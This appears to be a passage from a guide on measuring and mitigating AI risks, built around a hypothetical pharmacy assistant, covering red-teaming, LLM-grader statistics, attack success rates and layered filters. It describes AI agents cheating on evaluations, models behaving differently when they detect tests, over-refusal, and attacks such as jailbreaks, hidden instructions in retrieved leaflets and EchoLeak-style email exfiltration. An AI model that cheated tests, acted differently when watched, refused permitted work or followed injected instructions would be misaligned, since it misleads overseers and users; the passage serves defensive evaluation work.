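To look for gender bias, Microsoft's testers gave an image generator prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Repeating a prompt lets testers estimate how often the generator shows the secretary as a woman, but the estimate applies only to the prompts they chose. Even with thousands of automated attacks, a success rate may not measure what its name suggests, which is a problem for the measure stage. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing red-teaming, which identifies failures,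 with field testing, which shows how far those failures extend into regular use.

A red-teaming exercise that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the system may be safe or the testers may have run out of time or ideas. If the pharmacy's red team had consisted of six young adults without children, it might have reported no problems with the doses.

### The dispute over what red-teaming means

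President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, defined red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system. Feffer and colleagues objected that this left almost everything open, including which flaws to look for, who should take part and what to do with the results. In the six cases they studied, the goals ranged from finding specific national security threats to finding anything "harmful". Some developers held a single round, while others used each round to plan the next.

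Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people without necessarily protecting them. They had only public information and accepted that companies might be doing effective work in private. Their criticism therefore applies best to companies' public claims. Announcing that a product has been red-teamed proves very little unless the company also says what the testers tried.

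*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI companies have reduced red-teaming to looking for faults in a finished model. Red-teaming grew out of military war games, and practitioners later used it to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams involved in seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. At retirement, it would ask what happens to the stored data and whether users will expect the replacement to behave like the old system. Red teams would also continue to attack the model.

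Practitioners largely agree that red teams should attack whole systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red-teaming and argued that tests of a model alone miss important weaknesses. In one operation, they combined several weaknesses in an application to extract private user data. Microsoft later concluded from its work on agents that some failures appear only when testers follow a complete task through the whole system.

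The remaining disagreement is partly about terminology. Microsoft's teams already consider whether a system suits its purpose, but they do so in an impact assessment, and they examine the design through threat modelling. If "red-teaming" covered all of this as well, the term would become even vaguer than Feffer and colleagues found it. Still, Majumdar and colleagues have a point that it matters who asks these questions. A product team that fills in its own impact assessment has already decided that it wants to build the product, while an independent red team has less reason to approve it. Their proposal is untested, and they concede that it would require organisational changes and new tools, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems this unpredictable.

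Red-teaming still lacks common methods, as it did when both papers were published. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced work with US government testers on "more systematic and reproducible" ways to attack AI systems, including shared datasets and procedures. Until such methods exist, two companies that report a red-team exercise may have done very different things.

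### The External Red Team Alliance

In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Microsoft reasoned that finding many of the most serious failures takes specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge, and that no internal team has all of it. For example, a tester from another country might not know that "the pink stuff" is a medicine, or that local parents give it for every ailment.

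Through the alliance, Microsoft funded AI safety and security research at 18 university laboratories on six continents. The University of Washington's *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (2026) and NYU (2026) each reported a gift of $25,000. If every laboratory received the same, the total would be $450,000. The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft can't direct the research or require the laboratories to test anything for it. The company is also building a network of specialists who will take part in its red-team operations. This network could directly improve testing, although the announcement includes no promise to publish what the specialists find.

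### Ranking the risks

By now a team may have dozens of possible failures, too many to deal with at once. The traditional method is to score each risk for severity and likelihood and multiply the two. Suppose the pharmacy rates sending a customer to a branch that has closed at a severity of 1, and expects it in one conversation out of 100. It rates a dangerous overdose at 1,000 and expects one in a million conversations. The closed branch scores 0.01 and the overdose 0.001, so the team would deal with the closed branch first. At 20,000 conversations a day, the pharmacy could expect a dangerous overdose about every fifty days.

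Microsoft advises against multiplying severity by likelihood to rank risks when a system has a very large number of users. It recommends ranking risks by severity and using likelihood to choose the type of response. A rare but severe failure might go to a human reviewer, while a frequent one needs an automatic control. In its guidance for Azure customers, however, Microsoft still includes likely frequency in the ranking.

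Ranking by severity alone also has a weakness, because people can always imagine more disasters, and a team that put them all first would never reach the ordinary failures its customers meet every day. The ranking needs at least a rough estimate of likelihood, to separate harms that testers have produced from those someone has only imagined. Under either method, the pharmacy would put children's doses first, since the harm is severe and a tester has already made it happen. Hidden instructions in the leaflet library might come second, because the harm could be as severe but nobody has yet managed to cause it, and the closed branch would rank below both.

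## Measuring how often and how badly a system fails

The pharmacy chain has put children's doses at the top of its list of risks, and a tester's transcripts show that the assistant can get them wrong. In the measure stage, the team estimates how often the assistant gives unsafe dosing advice, as a share of conversations, and how severe the errors are. The team needs a definition of failure, a set of test conversations and a way to grade the answers. A mistake in any of these can produce a wrong percentage that still looks plausible.

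### Defining the failure

Two pharmacists may disagree about what counts as "unsafe dosing advice". One may count only doses above the leaflet's maximum, while the other may also count a correct dose if the assistant never asked whether the child had already taken a cold remedy containing the same drug. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most things people want to measure about generative AI are similarly open to interpretation. They want developers to borrow methods from social scientists, who have spent more than fifty years measuring contested ideas such as democracy and media bias.

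Their framework has four levels. The "background concept" is everything people might mean by a term, and the "systematized concept" is the explicit definition the team settles on. The "measurement instruments" are tools for applying that definition, such as scoring rules and instructions for graders, and the "measurements" are the resulting numbers. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. A team would choose which groups to consider, then search the research literature for observable signs, called indicators, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The team would then score each output by adding up the occurrences of each sign.

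The pharmacy's indicators might include a dose above the maximum for the child's weight, too short a gap between doses, and a failure to ask about other medicines. The pharmacists score severity, here from 1 to 10, instead of just counting indicators, because one tenfold overdose is far worse than two missing questions.

Wallach and colleagues separate the definition of a concept from the instruments that measure it, partly so that more people can dispute the definition. A children's nurse, for example, can challenge a written definition of unsafe advice more easily than a piece of grading software. Developers often skip this step. Two widely used tests for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave only broad definitions of a stereotype, so the paid workers who helped build them had to decide whether a factually true generalisation counted.

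### Generating and grading conversations

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) described an early Microsoft system for measuring defect rates. Experts wrote templates with blanks for details such as names and topics. A language model followed each completed template to play a user in a conversation with the system under test. GPT-4 then graded the conversation against the experts' written guidelines, and the software calculated the share of conversations that were defective.

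In a template for the pharmacy, the simulated user might play the parent of a child of a given age and weight, ask about a given medicine, and mention the unit of weight only if asked. With five ages, ten weights, two units and ten medicines, the template would produce 1,000 conversations. These would be useful for comparing two versions of the assistant, but like the red team's questions, they are not a fair sample of what customers ask. To estimate the real failure rate, the team needs test conversations that resemble ordinary traffic, perhaps based on questions customers have already asked at the counter.

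The grading guidelines contain definitions, examples and a threshold. On one illustrative ten-point scale for violent content, Magooda and colleagues treat a score of 7 or more as a defect. Their printed formula, however, counts only scores above the threshold, which could noticeably change the defect rate if many answers scored exactly 7. GPT-4 sometimes gave the same conversation different scores, so they had it grade each conversation several times and used the most common score.

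The researchers also compared GPT-4's scores with those of human graders on 266 answers, using a five-point scale for whether an answer was supported by its source documents. The scores matched exactly for 60% of the answers and were within one point for 80.5%. These figures are hard to judge because the researchers had not yet measured how often two human graders would agree.

The system found some large differences between three unnamed models. One reproduced protected song lyrics in 45.8% of tests, while the other two each did so in 17.9%. Those two also matched each other exactly on books and news, so the researchers suspected that their tests were missing differences between them.

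Magooda and colleagues warn that a defect rate of 0% means only that the system passed that set of tests. They also advise treating the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound, since missing harm is probably worse than raising a false alarm. This is a sensible precaution, but a grader can also overcount, as the pharmacy's grader does.

### From written policies to tests

At its Build conference in June, Microsoft (2026) announced a successor to this system called ASSERT, which is free software that turns a written policy into tests. Experts had to write the templates and guidelines for Magooda's system by hand, but ASSERT drafts the equivalent material for experts to correct.

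Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes the process. A language model first expands the policy into a detailed definition with patterns and edge cases, then drafts a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours. This stage draws on *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents two AI tools for defining contested concepts and tries them on hate-based rhetoric and "digital empathy". After people edit the list, ASSERT generates test cases for the conditions the developer has specified, including both harmless requests and attacks. It runs them and records the steps the system takes, such as which tools an agent uses. Finally, an automated grader labels each case and cites the policy item and the action that justify the label.

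The pharmacy's policy might require the assistant to ask for the unit of weight before giving a child's dose, and to answer ordinary questions about adult doses without sending the customer to a pharmacist. The second rule lets the team measure unnecessary refusals. Without it, an assistant that refused every question would get a perfect score.

Microsoft demonstrates ASSERT on a travel-planning agent that must not invent flight prices, exceed the user's budget or obey instructions hidden in search results. The agent refused unnecessarily in 40% of the scenarios and violated its policy in 60%, and a single combined score would have hidden that it failed in both ways. However, there were only five scenarios, and three violations out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The example therefore illustrates the report format well but provides very little evidence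 about the agent.

Microsoft, which developed ASSERT, tested it on five behaviours and three models. It found that ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as another Microsoft method, and separated strong systems from weak ones more than four times as well. ASSERT's graders typically agreed with people 80–90% of the time, compared with about 90% agreement between people. The company cautions that vague policies still produce vague tests, that simulated conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and that ASSERT's results do not certify compliance.

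### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

When failures are rare, a useless grader can still have a high rate of agreement with human reviewers. If 2.3% of the pharmacy's conversations contain a failure, a grader that approved every conversation would agree with the pharmacists 97.7% of the time but find none of the failures.

The team therefore needs to know the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable conversations it passes. The team estimates both by having pharmacists grade a separate set of conversations, called a calibration set, and comparing their verdicts with the grader's.

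Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and it flags 50 of 1,000 test conversations. The raw defect rate is 5%, but the flags include false alarms and the grader has missed some failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

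true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the pharmacy, this is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or about 2.3%. About 23 of the 1,000 conversations contained a failure, and the grader caught 21 of them. It also flagged 29 of the 977 acceptable conversations, so more than half of its flags were false alarms. If the test conversations resemble ordinary traffic, the system fails about 460 times a day.

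The estimate of 2.3% is uncertain for two reasons. It comes from only 1,000 conversations, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 3.9% even if the grader's sensitivity and specificity were known exactly. Those two figures are also estimates from a sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. If the pharmacists' calibration set contained 100 failures and 200 acceptable conversations, that interval would run from zero to about 5.4%. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about specificity, so having the grader score another 10,000 conversations would narrow the interval less than having pharmacists check a few hundred more.

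The correction works badly with a weak grader. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.65, the correction would divide by 0.3, turning a one-percentage-point error in the flagged rate into an error of more than three points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that the same division also magnifies any mismatch between the calibration set and the conversations being graded.

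The correction can produce a negative defect rate when a grader flags a smaller share of cases than its false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a classifier with a specificity of 0.968, which would flag 3.2% of cases even if there were nothing to find. The researchers therefore set their estimate to zero whenever the flagged rate fell below 3.2%. The pharmacy grader's false positive rate is 3%. If the chain improved its assistant and the grader then flagged only 2% of conversations, the formula would give a defect rate of about minus 1%.

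The improvement may also change how often the grader makes mistakes. The new version of the assistant asks more questions before it gives a dose, and a grader calibrated on the old version might mistake those questions for evasion. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that using one calibration for two models can make them appear to differ when they do not. The pharmacy therefore needs people to check the new version.

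### When nobody finds a failure

After the team adds its safeguards, pharmacists read 500 new conversations and find no failures, so the problem appears to be gone.

Suppose the true failure rate is *p*. The probability that all 500 conversations are free of failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure, so 0.6% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of conversations gives about the same bound, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. At 20,000 conversations a day, a 0.6% failure rate would mean 120 failures.

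The result is nevertheless strong evidence that the safeguards helped. If the rate were still 2.3%, the chance of 500 conversations without a failure would be less than one in 100,000. But if the chain tolerates only one failure in 10,000 conversations, the pharmacists would have to read about 30,000 without finding a failure to put the upper bound that low. That bound is valid only if they never overlook a failure and the conversations are a random sample of what customers ask. The team can't reuse the conversations it used to design the safeguards, because the assistant has been adapted to those.

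Companies often leave out the figures readers need for this calculation. Microsoft reports that people reviewed more than 2,000 pictures from its image generator MAI-Image-2 and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful, but it does not give the number. Even if the reviewers had found none in 2,000 pictures, the upper bound on the rate of potentially harmful pictures would have been about 0.15%, and it would have applied only to the kinds of prompts used in that review.

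### Whether the number measures the right thing

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but a team can also measure the wrong thing very precisely. Wallach and colleagues set out seven ways to question whether a measurement is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Applied to the pharmacy, they might look like this:

| Type of validity | Question | Possible problem at the pharmacy |
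|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and method look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the tests include no babies |
| Content | Does the definition cover the important parts of the concept, and do the instruments follow it? | Nurses point out that the definition ignores doses already taken |
| Convergent | Do the results resemble those of trusted measures of the same or a similar concept? | The grader's scores bear little relation to a hospital's scale for medication errors |
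| Discriminant | Do the results differ from measures of other concepts? | The grader is really penalising bad spelling |
| Hypothesis | Do the results confirm what people already know? | Pharmacists know that children's doses cause more errors, but the scores show no difference |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related events? | Medicines with high defect rates generate no more worried calls than others |
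| Consequential | What happens because of the measurement? | The team makes the assistant refuse more often, and parents ask a less careful chatbot |

Some developers told Wallach and colleagues that they already checked their graders against a labelled dataset and asked why that wasn't enough. The researchers replied that this check covers only one narrow kind of validity. If the labels reflect a poor definition, a grader can match them perfectly and still be wrong. Others objected that the framework would take a lot of work, and the researchers agreed. Their position paper offers arguments and examples but doesn't test whether teams that use the framework make better release decisions.

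Even a valid defect rate describes only the assistant's answers. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish these immediate effects from "second-order" effects, which depend on what people do next. Some parents will check the packet before giving the medicine, so an unsafe answer won't always lead to an unsafe dose. Others may gradually stop checking because the assistant is usually right. The team could not discover either behavior by grading simulated conversations.

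US government guidance on these problems is recent. NIST (2026) drafted guidelines (AI 800-2) on making automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible, and took public comments until 31 March. A related publication, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for evaluations.

### Comparing attack success rates

Developers often measure security by the attack success rate, which is meant to be the share of attacks that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates can be compared only if they describe comparable things and each accurately measures what it describes. They found that published comparisons often fail to meet one or the other of these conditions.

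In one study, a new method for breaking through the safeguards of a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an older method. But the older method made one attempt at each harmful request, while the new one generated 392 answers and submitted the most promising one. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each request to another Llama 2 model 50 times without any trick, with the randomness of the model's word choice set high. They got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attacks reportedly reached 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. Much of the apparent power of a sophisticated attack may therefore come from the number of attempts.

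Which failure rate matters depends on how many times a user is likely to try. A parent will probably ask a pharmacy chain's AI assistant about a dose once, so the chain needs the failure rate for a single attempt. Someone trying to extract other customers' data can keep trying, so for that threat the chain should measure success over many attempts.

The test requests can also be poorly chosen. One widely cited set of 160 "harmful" requests included "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?", which a model could answer without breaking its provider's rules under any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the set's political activities category. A high success rate on such a set may only show that the model is being helpful.

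Grader errors can make two equally safe systems look different. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. For the first system, it catches 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the safe answers, which gives an average measured failure rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. Other researchers found a similar problem in practice, when their graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's error rates separately for each system.

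NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead measures how much effort an automated attacker needs to break into each model. The center argues that ordinary security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are, because real attackers adapt when an attack fails.

### When good graders disagree

The correction for grader errors assumes every conversation has one right verdict. Suppose a parent asks about giving an extra dose, and the assistant replies that this is "sometimes fine, but check with your pharmacist". One pharmacist might call the answer safe, another might call it unsafe, and a third might think both verdicts are reasonable.

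*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when developers make people choose a single verdict in borderline cases and then select the automated grader that agrees with them most. People and models may settle these cases differently. When both verdicts seem reasonable, people might usually choose "safe", while a model that sees the same ambiguity usually chooses "unsafe". The model would then look like a poor grader even though it had understood the answer just as well as the people had.

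If the pharmacists must each choose one verdict and they split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe", they may hold firm and opposite views, or they may all think either verdict is reasonable and pick one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of these forced verdicts can recover the underlying opinions unless the instructions tell graders what to do when more than one verdict seems right.

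On a task that involved judging whether comments were toxic, the usual method would have led a team to reject the best of eight graders. It ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh. When the researchers instead let people select every verdict they considered reasonable, Mistral Small came first and Claude Sonnet 3.5 performed 30% worse.

The chain could ask its pharmacists to mark every verdict they find reasonable, or add a "could be either" option. It could then count a conversation as a failure if a substantial share of them thought "unsafe" was reasonable. For children's doses, that seems better than letting pharmacists resolve their doubts alone. This rule would also raise the defect rate without any change in the assistant, so the team should choose how to count failures before it sees the results.

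### Models that recognise tests

A team also learns little about real use from a test result if the model behaves differently when it classifies the situation as a test. Some models write out their reasoning as they work, and one check is to compare the model's behaviour when this text mentions a possible test with its behaviour when the text does not.

This check works only if the model's suspicion shows up in the text, and developers may not be able to rely on that. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that, based on the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. NIST has published research on a related problem, AI agents that cheat on standard evaluations to get higher scores.

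At the pharmacy, 1,000 neatly worded messages from the same template could look artificial to a model. The team could make its tests more realistic by using messages from customers who had consented, with the spelling mistakes left in. The same pharmacists could then grade a random sample of conversations from the first branches to use the assistant. If the failure rate there is clearly higher than in the tests, the team will have to find out whether real customers differ from the simulated ones or the assistant behaves differently in real use.

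## Reducing risks with layers of safeguards

The pharmacy's assistant gives unsafe dosing advice in about 2.3% of conversations, or 460 times a day. The team now adds safeguards to reduce that number. Every safeguard lets some failures through, so developers combine several, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms* sorts safeguards into four layers: the model, the safety system around it, the system message and grounding, and the user experience.

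### What each layer can stop

The model layer covers the choice of model and its training. A developer can remove violent or sexual pictures from the training data, so the model is less likely to learn to draw them, and can train the model to decline harmful requests. A company that rents a model has fewer options, but it can still choose a suitable one. Microsoft points out that a system that only sorts short texts into categories may not need a powerful general model, and that a simpler one is less likely to produce harmful content.

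Safety training doesn't teach a model the right dose of every medicine, and later changes can undo it. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning or compressing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. A team that checked only the quality of the model's answers would miss the change. People can also remove the protections on purpose, which the UK AI Security Institute says is quick and cheap. If the pharmacy chain ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it might also need its own filters and monitoring, which providers of rented models often supply.

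The safety system consists mainly of classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Microsoft's platform rates text at four levels of severity in five categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm, and task adherence. None of these categories covers medicine, so an answer that recommended ten times the right dose could pass every filter, and the chain has to build its own filter to catch such errors. Developers also need to check which protections are switched on. Microsoft's *Content risk mitigation strategies with Azure AI* told customers to enable some of them by hand, including the shield against prompt injection, and warned that text filtering might work less well in languages Microsoft had tested less.

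The system message is a set of standing instructions from the developer to the model. Microsoft recommends that it cover the model's task and limits, the format of its answers, examples of difficult cases, and rules against specific harms. Grounding means giving the model trusted text to answer from, as the pharmacy does with its leaflets. For Copilot Health, Microsoft uses a published framework to judge the credibility of health sources and shows answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments.

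A model can still misread a good leaflet or fail to follow an instruction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats fabrication as a normal failure of generative systems and recommends checking citations and reviewing an output before relying on it. It also advises developers to put nothing critical in the system message. Permissions are more reliable than instructions because ordinary software enforces them. For example, an assistant without access to customers' medical records cannot reveal them, whatever the prompt.

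In the user experience layer, designers can prevent some failures before the model receives a question. A form with a box for the child's weight and a menu for the unit would remove most of the confusion between pounds and kilograms. The application can also tell users that they are dealing with an AI, limit the AI to certain subjects, and ask for missing details. Copilot Health, for example, asks follow-up questions about details such as how long a symptom has lasted. Warnings are weaker because they only help people who read them, and a parent caring for a feverish child at night may skip them.

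### Controlling what an agent can do

If the chain later lets its assistant reorder prescriptions and email customers, a mistake could send someone the wrong medicine. The team would then have to control what the assistant does as well as what it writes.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual controls. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. The pharmacy's agent might be allowed to repeat an existing order but not change the dose, and to email only the customer it is talking to. The team could also run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps its mistakes from affecting other systems. The paper cites EchoLeak, a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker might have been able to make the assistant expose sensitive data by sending a specially written email, without the user clicking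 on anything. Giving the assistant access to less data would have limited what such an attack could expose.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, has the same access as its user. This stops employees from using the agent to bypass their company's access rules. However, this access doesn't meet the standard of least privilege, because a senior manager can usually open far more files than any one task requires.

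Cowork also asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. This exception saves many clicks, but a user who writes "email the team the results" has approved a message without reading it. Approval is most useful before actions that can't be undone. If the pharmacy's agent asked for permission before every leaflet search, people would soon click "yes" out of habit. Microsoft's red team already found the approval step to be the most consistent failure in agents.

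Logs let the team find out what the agent did and undo what can be undone, but they don't prevent harmful actions. People also need a way to stop an agent partway through a task. Microsoft's tools let administrators block or delete an agent, and users of Browse with Copilot, which operates websites for them, can watch each action and take over. An order is harder to stop once it has left the warehouse, so the pharmacy would want a pharmacist to approve it before dispatch.

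### Microsoft's image generators

Microsoft describes adding safeguards to MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 one layer at a time. The developers first removed content such as explicit violence and child sexual abuse imagery from the training data. They then tested MAI-Image-1 without any external filters. It produced a limited set of harmful images when testers gave it harmful prompts, especially "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get around a model's safety training.

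Next, the team switched on classifiers that screened both prompts and images. A tool that rewrites users' prompts before the model receives them added some protection. The team tested this version on the company's own adversarial prompts and found a few images that needed a closer look, most of them mild or ambiguous. It then added more detectors and tested the system on a public benchmark. The strengthened filters blocked more images, and the remaining cases were highly ambiguous.

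In the last step, the child-safety review led the team to make the filter stricter. The team accepted the extra false blocks because the possible harm to children was so serious.

MAI-Image-2 started with the same filters. People reviewed more than 2,000 pictures, and the few potentially harmful ones were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Similar pictures appeared only sporadically in further tests, so the team attributed them to random variation. The filters blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children. Before offering the model on Foundry, its platform for developers, Microsoft added classifiers and stricter filtering of pictures involving children. In consumer applications such as Bing Image Creator, it also used system messages to make the model more cautious in doubtful cases, and AI judges to check the finished pictures.

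Testing the raw model first was sensible because it gave the team a baseline for judging the filters. But Microsoft publishes very few figures from these tests. It doesn't report how often the raw model produced harmful pictures, what share of them each filter stopped, or how many harmless requests the stricter threshold blocked. Even random failures occur at some rate, and a popular image generator could produce them every day.

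The company's other documents don't provide the missing information. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), the red team attacked the model across eight categories of harm before and after the safeguards were added, and the number of findings "decreased significantly". Most of the remaining failures took moderate to high effort to reproduce. For a later version, the *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports only that safety was "broadly consistent with the prior model version".

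### What two filters achieve together

With failure rates, a team can estimate what each layer contributes. Suppose the pharmacy adds a filter that stops 80% of unsafe answers. The failure rate falls from 2.3% to 0.46%, or 92 unsafe answers a day. A second filter stops half of all unsafe answers when the team tests it alone. If the two filters fail independently, the second also stops half of the answers that get past the first:

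2.3% × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.23%

That leaves 46 unsafe answers a day. But the answers that get past the first filter may also be the most likely to get past the second. If the second filter stops only a tenth of them, the failure rate is 2.3% × 0.20 × 0.90, or about 0.41%, which is 83 unsafe answers a day.

The pharmacy's filters could easily share a weakness. If the assistant records the weight of a 33-pound (15-kilogram) child as 33 kilograms, and both filters use that figure to calculate the maximum dose, both will allow more than twice the safe amount. A filter that used the child's age instead would be more likely to catch the mistake.

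*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that the benefit of layering safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If five safeguards each failed 1% of the time, independently of one another, all five would fail together only once in ten billion times. If they all had the same weakness, the last four would add nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* objects that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth".

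OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 provides the figures for this calculation. The company tested the image generator with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and an automated grader found that 685 of the 3,112 results violated OpenAI's policy. The filter that checks pictures caught 87.3% of the 685, and the filter that checks prompts caught 77.2%. If the filters had failed independently, about 20 of the 685 pictures (2.9%) would have passed both, but 27 (3.9%) did.

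When the same generator used its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before drawing, the two filters together missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures, close to the 12.1% expected if their errors were independent. Both filters were weaker in this mode, but the generator produced far fewer forbidden pictures (6.7% of results instead of 22.0%). The share of all results that were either harmless or blocked was therefore almost the same in both modes, at just over 99%.

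A safeguard adds less protection when it works in the same way as one already in place. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested several safeguards on 300 harmful requests. A small Qwen model with no added safeguards produced the harmful content for 34.0% of them. Marking the user's message as data and telling the model not to treat it as instructions cut this to 20.3%. Adding a reminder of the model's safety rules only lowered it to 18.3%, since both methods rely on the model following an extra instruction. When the model also reread each answer in a separate context and withheld it if it seemed harmful, the rate fell to 9.7%.

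An earlier version of the design used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection. The classifier labeled 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers removed the classifier and protected every request.

Using one AI model to check another doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of models whose errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Ordinary programs can share faults too. An experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently, and a recent repetition with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial overlap.

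Measuring the overlap takes care. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that two safeguards may be weak against the same types of request without failing on the same prompt. Since every safeguard in a working system receives the same prompt, researchers have to test each one on the prompts that got past the others. Even then, the results can be hard to interpret. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a study of seven safeguards in which changing how the results were labelled changed which pair seemed to share a weakness. The pharmacy has an easier task because it mainly needs the combined failure rate. It can run both filters on the same conversations and count the unsafe answers that pass both.

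### The cost of false blocks

Filters also stop acceptable answers. Of the pharmacy's 20,000 daily conversations, about 19,540 contain no unsafe advice. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, it stops nearly 200 legitimate conversations a day.

The first filter is probably justified despite its false blocks, because it also stops 368 unsafe answers. The second is harder to justify. At the same false-block rate, it would interrupt almost 200 more legitimate conversations. It would stop another 46 unsafe answers if the filters fail independently, but only nine if their failures overlap as much as in the second calculation. With that much overlap, the second filter would interrupt about 21 legitimate conversations for every additional unsafe answer it stopped.

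OpenAI found a similar pattern in an earlier image generator. In one test in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), 96.9% of results were safe when filters checked prompts and pictures. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised that share to 97.5%, but the share of results without unnecessary refusals fell from 89.9% to 83.0%.

Bayoumi and colleagues measured how often models with safeguards wrongly refused harmless requests, using 250 that were worded to resemble harmful ones. Their full set of safeguards raised the share refused from 9.6% to 19.6% on the Qwen model and from 8.0% to 25.6% on a small Llama model. These rates would be much lower in normal use because ordinary customers make fewer such requests. Most of the extra refusals came from the added instructions and few from the check on the answer, which suggests that a team could drop some instructions and keep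 most of the protection.

Instead of blocking a doubtful conversation, the pharmacy could have the assistant ask another question or pass the conversation to a pharmacist. With two filters, pharmacists would receive nearly 400 false alarms a day, so the chain would have to pay for a good deal of their time.

### When attackers try again

These calculations assume that users aren't trying to defeat the system's filters. Researchers have repeatedly found that many published defences that did well against a fixed list of attacks fail when attackers can adapt their methods and try again.

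The usual reply is that layers still make an attack take more effort and limit the damage when one succeeds. Bayoumi and colleagues designed their safeguards to increase the effort required, without expecting to prevent every attack. When they gave an automated attacker ten attempts at each harmful request, the safeguards cut its success rate from 74.3% to 45.0% on the Qwen model and from 47.7% to 11.7% on the Llama model. The protection varies a lot between models, and an attacker with more than ten attempts would probably succeed more often.

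Safeguards that limit damage depend less on recognising attacks than filters do. If instructions hidden in the pharmacy's leaflet library got past every filter, the assistant still couldn't reveal medical records it has no permission to open. But it could give a parent the wrong dose, because it is meant to answer questions about doses. To reduce that risk, the pharmacy chain needs a check that attackers can't influence by editing a leaflet, such as a table of maximum doses that only its pharmacists can change.

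## Deciding whether and how to release

If the pharmacy's two filters fail independently, they leave a failure rate of about 0.23%, or 46 unsafe answers a day. Reviewers must now decide, at the release gate, whether customers may use the assistant. Software companies held this kind of review long before generative AI. One example is the Final Security Review in Microsoft's secure development method.

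### What the reviewer needs to know

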